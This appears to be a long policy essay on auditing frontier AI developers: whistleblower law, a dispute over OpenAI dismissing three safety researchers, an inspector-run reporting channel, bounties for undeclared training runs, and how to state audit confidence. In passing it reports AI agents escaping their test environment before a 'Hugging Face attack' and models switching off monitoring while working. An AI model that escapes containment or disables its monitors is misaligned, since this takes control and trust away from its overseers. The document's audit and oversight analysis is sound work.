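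Fear of losing a job appears to keep people quiet. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator when American states raised unemployment benefits, which reduce the income lost through dismissal. Those benefits would mean little to an AI researcher, whose main loss would be shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). A closer equivalent for AI researchers would be a contract term that keeps a dismissed whistleblower's shares vesting in a separate account until an outside arbitrator has decided why the company dismissed her.

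### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' written reasoning readable so people could monitor it. Wang had signed the July statement on pacing AI development.

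The fullest account so far of OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information had claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI was investigating the leak. It suspected the three of passing design secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, whom METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face inquiry. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

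Korbak and Balesni both linked their dismissals to their contact with outsiders. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company had accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email.

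In a statement quoted by The Indian Express (2026), OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It also claimed to have found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
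|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Repeated policy violations that went beyond work with an outside evaluator | Safety advocacy or contact with outsiders, with other reasons as a pretext |
| Confidential information | All three mishandled it | None of them gave it to outsiders; Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared |
| Signal | Staff had no approval to use it, but this wasn't the only reason | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice, according to Korbak |
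| The executive's email | The access itself wasn't a problem | Wang opened one sensitive email by mistake, reported it immediately, and had asked to lose the access nearly a year earlier |
| Explanation | An investigation established the violations | Nobody explained in writing what information they had mishandled |

Greenblatt has since denied giving confidential information to The Information, and METR has hired him. OpenAI later alleged a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but still published no details. The company has disclosed two cases in which its models switched off monitoring while they worked. Those cases support the researchers' concern about monitoring but are not evidence of why OpenAI fired them.

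Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Instead, it signed a new agreement with METR in November, though a narrower one than METR had proposed. OpenAI had also told staff that it strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, but Mowshowitz points out that it would have had reason to say so whether or not it meant to follow them. He thinks a useful early test is whether OpenAI sets out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, as the researchers had asked.

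### Learning from a disputed case

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI may have proof that it can't publish without exposing secrets or private details. Or the researchers may have broken a minor rule that the company would have overlooked in anyone else. An earlier case is grounds for suspicion but not proof. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak, and he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders.

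An inspector with access to OpenAI could learn more by comparing the three with their colleagues. The inspector could check how many other employees used Signal with outsiders, or kept access to an inbox they no longer needed, and what happened to them. OpenAI's explanation would look much weaker if it had ignored the same conduct by 20 people who never criticised it, and stronger if it had also dismissed people with no interest in safety policy for that conduct. The inspector would need the investigation file, and should ask the three for consent before reading their private messages.

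Whichever side is right, the dismissals may have made staff less willing to talk to evaluators. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said former colleagues worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Both accounts come from people with a grievance, and OpenAI says it encourages internal debate. Still, an inspector who arrived the following week should have treated staff silence as weaker evidence that nothing was wrong, and could have used a protected survey to measure how afraid staff were.

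The case also suggests that the contract should require the company, before an inspection starts, to give every employee who will deal with the inspectors a written statement of what they may discuss and which tools they may use. If OpenAI's account is right, this would have made the breach easier to avoid and to prove, and if the researchers' account is right, it would have made it harder for the company to present permitted contact as misconduct.

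The inspectors should also learn when the company dismisses or suspends someone who has spoken to them. Asking about particular people would reveal who had spoken to them, so Tarnbrook could instead send the inspectors a monthly list of everyone who had left, changed teams or lost access to a system, with the stated reason. The inspectors would privately compare this list with their own list of contacts.

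### What the law protects

Three laws or proposed laws deal directly with reports from AI company staff. They differ most in whom they cover and who must receive the report.

| | California SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Bill, still pending in early November 2026 |
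| People covered | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, job applicants, trainees, shareholders and directors | Current and former employees |
| Contractors | No | Yes, including people who work for subcontractors and suppliers | Yes, current and former independent contractors |
| Disclosures that count | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | Breaches of the AI Act | Security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, breaches of federal law involving AI, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
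| Protected recipients | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | The company's reporting channel and public authorities; the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a superior, or a colleague who can deal with the problem |

All three require only reasonable grounds for believing the information, so an honest mistake doesn't remove the protection.

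California's SB 53 defines covered employees narrowly. The definition probably includes a safety researcher, but not an engineer who restarts training jobs or a contractor who rates answers. The law protects reports of catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also protects reports that a developer has broken the state's frontier AI law, for example by making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the threshold for catastrophic risk but leave out this second ground. An older California law also protects ordinary employees who report breaches of law to the authorities or a superior.

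SB 53 requires the largest developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and to send them monthly updates. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That helps with proving the employer's motive, one of the hardest parts of a retaliation case, since employers rarely give retaliation as the reason.

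The California Attorney General, who can receive these reports, has already shown an interest in such problems. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. No court has yet decided whether this is true. If it is, an employee who had noticed the signs could have been a valuable source at the time.

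The European Union's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and can return to answer questions or check progress. Until August 2026, people who used the tool had weaker legal protection, because the Whistleblower Directive did not expressly cover the AI Act. The Directive now puts the burden on an employer to justify any harm it does to someone who has reported. It also excuses the disclosure of a trade secret if the reporter reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach.

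These protections operate through the employment law of EU countries. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool, but an EU rule against dismissal may give her little protection. She might also be reporting something the Act doesn't prohibit, since lawyers disagree about whether it covers models a company has not released.

**The federal bill.** The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover many dangers that are not yet illegal. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack and warned the government. They say it is unclear whether present law would have given her any protection. Under the bill, she could complain to the Secretary of Labor and go to court if no final decision came within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice the pay she had lost, and compensation. A company could not make her sign these rights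 away.

The bill would still leave a gap in protection for contractors. It restrains "employers", which it defines as those who pay the person for the work. If Tarnbrook told its subcontractor to drop a data-labelling worker who had complained, the subcontractor would be the employer, and it is doubtful whether the worker could use the bill against Tarnbrook.

Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass the bill quickly in late September by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly identical terms in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described that bill's future as uncertain.

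None of these measures clearly protects someone who reports to a private inspector. SB 53 lists who can receive a protected report, and the list does not include evaluators such as METR. The federal bill would protect a report to someone "working for the employer" who can investigate. A court might conceivably apply this to Accenture, which Anthropic pays, but it would be harder to apply to METR, which takes no payment. Staff could therefore be legally safer talking to the less independent evaluator. EU law partly solves this by letting a company appoint an outsider, including an auditor, to run its internal reporting channel. Elsewhere, staff would depend on what the company promises in a contract.

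### A channel run by the inspectors

Tarnbrook should therefore promise in writing, to both its staff and the inspectors, that it will not punish anyone for reporting in good faith through the inspectors' channel or treat such a report as a breach of confidentiality. The promise should cover contractors and former staff, and Tarnbrook should require its subcontractors to make the same promise. Employees need to be able to enforce the promise themselves, because the inspectors may not be there to help once their contract ends.

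The channel should run on the inspectors' own server and keep nothing on the staff member's phone. The OpenAI case shows why an ordinary messaging app is a poor choice. Security staff couldn't read messages that had disappeared, but they could see who the contact was and that someone had turned on the deletion setting, and both became part of the case. A web page leaves fewer traces on the phone. SecureDrop, free software that many newsrooms use, gives each source a random passphrase instead of an account. The source uses it to return and read replies, so investigators can ask questions without learning who the source is.

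Instructions on the page should tell people not to use a company laptop, the company network, or a personal phone with the company's management software on it. They should also warn against pasting from internal documents, since the wording or hidden marks in a file can identify who opened it. Before using each fact, inspectors should ask how many other people know it.

Follow-up questions make an anonymous report much more useful. Inspectors could do little with a message that reads only "There was another model in the spring," but they could reply to ask which month, which group of machines, and where a record would be. If the answers point to a job log from May, they can request that month's logs for every team without mentioning the message. Inspectors should check for replies at least twice a week and tell reporters when they will do so, because a frightened person who hears nothing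 may give up or go to a journalist.

Data-labelling workers and data-centre technicians will not see a notice on Tarnbrook's internal website, so the subcontractor and the operator should send them the reporting channel's address directly, in the languages they work in. The channel should stay open for a year after the inspection, since people often feel freer to talk once they have changed jobs or sold their shares.

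**Trade secrets.** A reporter should describe the problem and say where the evidence is, but not send the evidence. The inspectors can then get the file from Tarnbrook under the access agreement, which protects the secret and gives them a better copy. The page should list what nobody may send, such as model weights, passwords, customer data and detailed model designs. If someone sends them anyway, one designated inspector should seal the material unread and tell Tarnbrook what kind of material arrived, leaving out anything that might identify the sender.

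Sometimes the information staff need to report is confidential. Anthropic's staff, for example, are not allowed to share model architecture with METR, even if the architecture is what worries them. The rule could let staff describe the consequence without explaining the design. They could say "The new model does much of its reasoning in a form we can't read", which would warn the inspectors without telling a competitor how to build the model. For the rare case that needs more detail, Tarnbrook and the inspectors could agree beforehand on an outside specialist who may examine the design and report only whether the concern is justified.

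American federal trade secret law also gives an employee or contractor immunity if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosure to an inspector or a report of a danger that breaks no law. The page should explain this and name independent lawyers. The pool that pays the inspectors could pay these lawyers too.

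A channel like this would conflict with OpenAI's rule that Apollo must involve the company if unlisted staff approach Apollo. OpenAI could keep that rule for ordinary technical discussions and make an exception for reports of concealment or danger.

The inspectors should give anyone named in a report a chance to reply before publication. If a report describes an immediate danger, the inspectors may need to tell the board or a regulator the same day. The page should state this clearly so that people can decide what to send.

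### Whether rewards bring out more reports

Dyck and colleagues found some of the best evidence that money encourages employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the US government can receive roughly 15% to 30% of the money recovered. This reward is available more often in health care than elsewhere because the government pays for so much medical care. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries, though the reward may not explain the whole gap because health care differs from other industries in many ways. Dyck and colleagues also found no sign that rewards had produced more frivolous lawsuits.

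The federal AI bill offers no reward for reporting. Legal 500 notes that an AI employee could still seek one under the False Claims Act if a company had defrauded the government, perhaps by overstating what its AI could do. The securities regulator also pays people whose information leads to penalties above $1 million. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, an employee who thought it had misled investors about a safety problem could report that to the regulator. Neither scheme would pay someone for reporting an undeclared model if no fraud was involved.

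### A bounty for undeclared computing

A bounty would pay anyone who led inspectors to undeclared computing. Undeclared computing suits a reward better than most subjects because inspectors can check a report against machine logs, power records and invoices. A claim that a safety team had lost its independence would be much harder to judge.

The payment has to be worth the risk to the reporter. Let R be the bounty, p the chance that the inspectors confirm the report, S what the reporter's own shares would lose on confirmation, r the chance that the company identifies her, and L what that would cost her. Reporting pays when

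p × R > p × S + r × L, or R > S + (r × L) ÷ p

Suppose a Tarnbrook engineer holds $3 million of shares and expects the news to cut their value by 20%, or $600,000. She thinks the inspectors have a 70% chance of confirming her report and the company has a 10% chance of identifying her, which would cost her $3.5 million. She would need a bounty of $1.1 million to break even, or about $700,000 if a safer channel cut the chance of identification to 2%. A contractor with no shares and $35,000 of income at risk would break even at $5,000, even with the weaker channel.

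Bounties therefore do little to offset the incentive that equity gives staff to stay silent. An Anthropic employee with about $66 million of stock would need more than $13 million to make up for a 20% fall in the share price. A bounty that large might also lead managers to tell fewer people about a project, as Zheng's research on high rewards suggests. A bounty of perhaps $100,000 would be more useful for encouraging reports from contractors, data-centre technicians and former staff who have sold their shares. It might also persuade an employee who already wanted to speak.

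**False reports.** A contractor could reasonably report every unfamiliar model name she sees, since a wrong guess does her little harm. Suppose 2,000 employees and contractors are eligible to report, and 2% of them send a mistaken report. The inspectors would receive 40 false reports along with, say, two genuine ones, and checking all 42 at two days each would take 84 days of their time. If every report had to give a date, a group of machines and a place to look for a record, the inspectors could compare each one with the weekly computing account in about an hour. If that eliminated 36 of the false reports, six reports would be left to investigate, and the total time, including the comparisons, would fall to about 17 days.

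Payment should depend on a record that the reporter couldn't have created. Otherwise an administrator could start a large job, leave it undeclared, and claim the bounty. The rules should exclude anyone who started or approved the job, unless a superior ordered it. They should also exclude people who knowingly send a false report, but not those who make honest mistakes, because penalising them would deter the people inspectors most want to hear from.

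If the reward grew with the amount of computing used in a hidden run, an employee could earn more by waiting to report it while it continued. A payment that started at a fixed amount and shrank each month after she learned of the run would encourage her to report early. She should be able to warn the company first without losing credit for the earlier date. The US Securities and Exchange Commission allows this by dating the tip from the internal report if the employee comes to the agency within 120 days.

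A bounty can encourage leaks because it gives staff a reason to copy secret files as proof. A company looking for the source of a leak could also plausibly claim that anyone who had talked to inspectors did it for the money, which would have made things worse for OpenAI's three researchers. Inspectors can reduce both problems by paying staff for the location of a record but not for documents. Anyone who gave the information to a competitor or published it for profit would forfeit the bounty.

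These rules would not stop someone from selling the same secret elsewhere, and a competitor might pay far more than $100,000 for the design of an unreleased model. But that person could already do so without a bounty, and the inspectors would ask only for the date and place of a job. Funding the bounty is a larger practical problem, because Tarnbrook could hardly be trusted to reward people for exposing it. The money should come from a common pool, and someone outside the inspection team should decide whether a report qualifies.

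## Stating how far the findings can be trusted

Suppose nobody tells Tarnbrook's inspectors about an undeclared model, even for a bounty, and none of their other checks reveals one. They could truthfully write, "We found no evidence of an undeclared model." But so could a team that had spent two days reading documents the company chose. Readers also need to know how likely the inspectors were to find an undeclared model if one existed.

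### What a clean result is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance, before an inspection, that a company is concealing a serious breach. The inspectors make three checks. Each would catch half of such breaches, none ever raises a false alarm, and all three come back clean. If p is the chance of a breach before the inspection and m is the chance that all three checks would miss it, the chance that remains is

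p × m ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)

If the checks fail independently, m is 0.5³ = 0.125, and the remaining chance is 0.0125 ÷ 0.9125, or about 1.4%.

But all three checks could fail for the same reason. The inspectors might have interviewed the training team, read its logs and watched it demonstrate its systems. If the team had agreed on a false account and prepared the logs and demonstration to match, any problem that got past one check would get past the others. Then m would be 0.5, the same as for a single check, and the remaining chance would be 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%.

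Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It can happen when a backup pump runs off the same power cable as the main one.

Most inspections probably fall between these extremes. Suppose staff coordinate in a fifth of breaches and defeat every check when they do. In the other breaches, the checks fail independently and each catches 62.5%, so each catches half of all breaches. Three clean results then leave a 2.6% chance of a breach. A fourth check of the same kind would reduce that chance to 2.3%, and adding more could not bring it below 2.2%. A fourth check that catches half of breaches whether or not staff coordinate would reduce it to 1.3%.

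Inspectors should therefore choose checks that rely on different people and systems. They can list who could defeat each one. At Tarnbrook, the training team could defeat checks based on interviews, the training logs and the list of models. It would find it much harder to defeat checks based on the power company's bills or the dated instructions a subcontractor sent to labelling workers. Two teams of inspectors who read the same logs with the same AI tool have also done little more than a single check.

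The remaining chance depends heavily on the starting one.

| Chance of a breach before the inspection | After three clean, independent checks | If one cause defeats all three |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| 30% | 5.1% | 17.6% |

Readers will disagree about which row applies, so the inspectors should publish both their conclusion and their estimate of m. A reader who distrusts the company can then start from 30%.

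Inspectors can calculate or measure some of what they need to estimate m. Sampling theory gives the chance of drawing a bad record, and planting documents shows how often a search tool finds them. For interviews they have to rely on judgement, and they should tell readers so. To test a whole inspection, Tarnbrook's board could ask a few employees to run a harmless undeclared job and see whether the inspectors find it. The result would probably overstate the inspectors' ability, because those employees would have less reason to hide the job well than people with a lot of money at stake.

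### Weighing evidence that points both ways

Inspectors will often have evidence both for and against a finding. Suppose the inspectors at Tarnbrook have three pieces of evidence about the spring run. For each one, they estimate how likely they would be to see it if Tarnbrook had trained an undeclared model, and how likely if it hadn't.

| Evidence | Chance if there was an undeclared model | Chance if there wasn't | Ratio |
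|---|---|---|---|
| About 3% of the computing remains unexplained | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| A test request names Heron, which isn't on the declared list | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Nobody discloses an undeclared model in 60 interviews | 70% | 100% | 0.7 |

The inspectors estimate that interviewing 20 people who knew about the run would have a 30% chance of exposing it. The chance would be 88% if each person decided independently whether to reveal it, but the same fear might silence all 20.

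A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The inspectors multiply those odds by the three ratios:

1/9 × 2 × 8 × 0.7 ≈ 1.24

Odds of 1.24 to 1 mean a chance of about 55%. The head of testing then explains that Heron was a second name for a declared model. Someone hiding the run could easily say the same, so his word alone should barely change the estimate. But if the hashes in the secured records show that Heron and the declared model are the same file, the request no longer counts against Tarnbrook, and the chance falls to about 13%. It stays above 10% because the unexplained computing raises the estimate slightly more than the silence in the interviews lowers it.

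The inspectors can multiply the ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If two employees heard about Heron from the same colleague, their accounts should count as one. The inputs are also rough, so a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. If the starting chance is between 5% and 20%, the final estimate would be between about 7% and 26%.

In its study of research speed at Anthropic, METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, a wider range than the benchmark index's confidence interval, according to Infobae. The interval doesn't account for every problem with the index, which covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement. METR also graded its sources, calling the staff polls on Slack very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed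 up the whole company by the same amount.

### How much misconduct goes undetected

The 10% starting chance in these examples is invented. Research on corporate fraud gives a rough idea of how much misconduct stays hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated that normally only about a third of corporate fraud comes to light.

The researchers used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, as a natural experiment. About a fifth of large listed American companies had used Andersen in 2001 and needed new auditors after the collapse. The new auditors had strong reasons to look hard for misconduct, as did journalists and investors betting on a fall in the share price. The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that came to light by the end of 2003 and had begun before December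 2001, too early for the extra scrutiny to have deterred it.

They assumed that the two groups had been equally prone to fraud, and that the scrutiny exposed all the fraud at former Andersen clients. On those assumptions,

share normally detected = rate found at other companies ÷ rate found at former Andersen clients

| Measure of misconduct | Cases | Estimated share normally detected |
|---|---|---|
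| Alleged fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Shareholder lawsuits alleging securities fraud | 63 | 47% |
| Enforcement releases by the securities regulator | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues consider the top two measures the most reliable here. Combining them gives 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. They infer that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with an interval of 7% to 14%.

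The assumption that the groups were alike is fairly well supported. On eight measures from before the collapse, Andersen's clients looked no more prone to fraud than other companies. From 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had presumably faded, there was no statistically clear difference between the groups. The other assumption, that the scrutiny exposed all fraud, is probably false, since some must have gone undetected. In that case the share normally detected is even lower than a third, which is why the researchers call their estimate of hidden fraud a lower bound.

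The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction. New auditors who feared becoming the next Andersen may have challenged doubtful accounts that another auditor would have accepted, so some of the extra findings may reflect stricter judgement rather than hidden fraud. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they use the word "fraud" loosely. The lawsuits ended in settlements, so no court established intent, and corrected accounts aren't necessarily fraudulent.

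The estimate also rests on few cases. The 29% figure implies seven cases among Andersen's former clients and 14 elsewhere, and two fewer at the former clients would have raised it to 41%. A draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014) had estimated that a quarter of fraud was detected and that one in seven companies engaged in it.

Auditors made only 10% of the fraud detections in the same researchers' earlier study of whistleblowers. If only a third of frauds are detected, auditors would have exposed roughly 3% of all fraud at large companies.

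The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members about cases they have investigated. In its *Occupational Fraud 2024*, external audits uncovered 3% of cases and tips uncovered 43%. Frauds found by external auditors had typically lasted 18 months, compared with 12 months for those found through tips. In *Occupational Fraud 2026*, which covers 2,402 cases, tips again uncovered 43%, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Only 11% of the cases involved no attempt at concealment.

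These percentages are shares of detected frauds, so they don't measure how likely each method is to find a fraud. Auditors who found 3% of known cases may have been able to find many more, because employees may have reported some cases before the auditors arrived. Some of the organisations may have had no external audit. The survey also excludes frauds that nobody detected, and most of its cases involve people stealing from their employer, which managers usually want to stop.

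All these figures transfer poorly to AI developers. Financial fraud leaves a false number in accounts that must eventually match the cash, whereas a company can drop an unfavourable safety test without making any other record wrong. Investors and lawyers can make money by exposing fraud at a listed company, but few people could do so by exposing a weak safety test. The Andersen experiment also needed thousands of companies and a shared legal definition of misconduct, while there are only a handful of frontier AI developers and no agreed list of serious breaches.

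Some differences might make concealment at an AI developer easier to detect. An evaluator who stays for months can investigate more thoroughly than an auditor who checks a sample of accounts, and many AI staff already speak publicly about safety. Nobody knows whether the overall detection rate would be higher or lower than a third. Inspectors could use 10% as one starting point among several, but they shouldn't present it as the measured rate of concealment at AI companies.

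### Whether AI safety claims can be audited yet

Inspectors can't estimate their chance of finding a breach unless they know what would count as one. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, thinks much of the discussion of auditing skips this step. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers verification a valuable role for outsiders but premature, because AI companies' claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" to confirm or disprove.

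She is mainly concerned about the risk that people lose control of AI. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of how well models behave, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. It is also hard to say confidently how large the risk could be even a few months ahead, since AI might suddenly start improving itself much faster. No company's public claims cover all the important questions.

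Cotra therefore wants companies and outsiders to produce far more evidence before anyone tries to certify safety. Outside investigators would form hypotheses about a risk, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists who don't profit from faster development could join the debate over standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. She accepts that secrecy and limited staff will prevent complete openness. METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

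Her argument also matters for concealment. If a company describes a risk as "low", no log file could contradict that description, so its staff don't need to falsify anything. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An inspector would have trouble naming a fact that fits one label but not the other.

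The same Anthropic document contains one of the better arguments for auditing now. In it, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. An inspector can check whether a filter is on without a mature science of AI risk. A test message sent through the contractors' system might have revealed the gap months earlier.

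| Claim a company might make | What would disprove it | Can inspectors check it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Our biological-weapons filters screened every conversation last year | One unscreened conversation | Yes, using traffic logs and test messages |
| We trained no undeclared model with more than 10²⁵ operations | The model itself, or strong evidence of the run | Largely, if they state their chance of missing it |
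| AI has not doubled the speed of our research | A speed-up clearly above two | Partly, because the error may be too large to settle it |
| The risk of losing control of our models is very low | Nobody has agreed on this | Not yet |

Anthropic has made a claim like the one about research speed. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that the company set its threshold at AI speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it said it didn't believe its models had reached that point, and it invited METR to investigate. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 spans the threshold, and METR attributed only about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Cotra's own reading, quoted by Mowshowitz, was that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. Because the claim was precise, METR could produce evidence that challenged the company, though it couldn't settle the question.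 But Anthropic's redactions left METR's report much less open than Cotra wants.

Even vague claims can benefit from outside review. METR concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support the company's view that the risk from automated research was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with METR's review.

Brundage and colleagues also define auditing to include comparing what a company does with its own policies, the law and industry best practice, as well as checking its claims. They doubt that openness alone can replace auditing, since many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want companies and auditors to pilot the more demanding audits soon, because auditors need practice and the methods need improvement.

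The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Inspectors can already audit what a company did, such as which models it trained and whether its filters ran. For broader claims about risk, they should publish the evidence and their reasoning instead of a certificate. In both cases, they can first ask the company to restate each important claim so that a record could disprove it. They can also report any refusal.

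### A model findings paragraph

Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. METR already follows some useful conventions. Its *Frontier Risk Report* gives the exact dates of the assessment and states in one sentence whether redactions mattered. In its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) listed public and non-public evidence separately.

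A finding about past conduct doesn't become false when the company changes, but readers may wrongly treat it as a description of the present. It therefore needs an expiry date as well. Tarnbrook's inspectors might write:

> From 7 September to 11 December, we examined whether Tarnbrook trained an undeclared model with 10²⁵ or more operations between 1 January and 31 August. We had access to its offices, its rented data centre and its training records, but not to customer data or personal phones. We did not find such a model but cannot rule one out. We put the chance that one exists at about 13%, up from 10% before the inspection. Starting from 5% would give 7%, and starting from 20% would give 26%. If there was such a model, we think there was a 60% chance that our computing account would show a gap like the one we found, and a 30% chance that our interviews would expose the model. These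 figures are judgements. About 3% of the computing remains unexplained. Tarnbrook refused to give us its AI agents' transcripts for April because they contained customer data, and rejected our offer to have a custodian remove that data. We therefore give no opinion on what those agents did. Tarnbrook also redacted two passages from this report, one of which contains the measurements behind our estimate of how efficiently its chips ran, so readers cannot check that estimate. Staff statements are our only evidence for the purpose of 11 experiments, which used 4% of the computing. Our finding does not cover training after 31 August, and it expires on 31 March, or earlier if Tarnbrook adds a computing supplier or changes how it records training jobs. We will withdraw it sooner if new evidence contradicts it.
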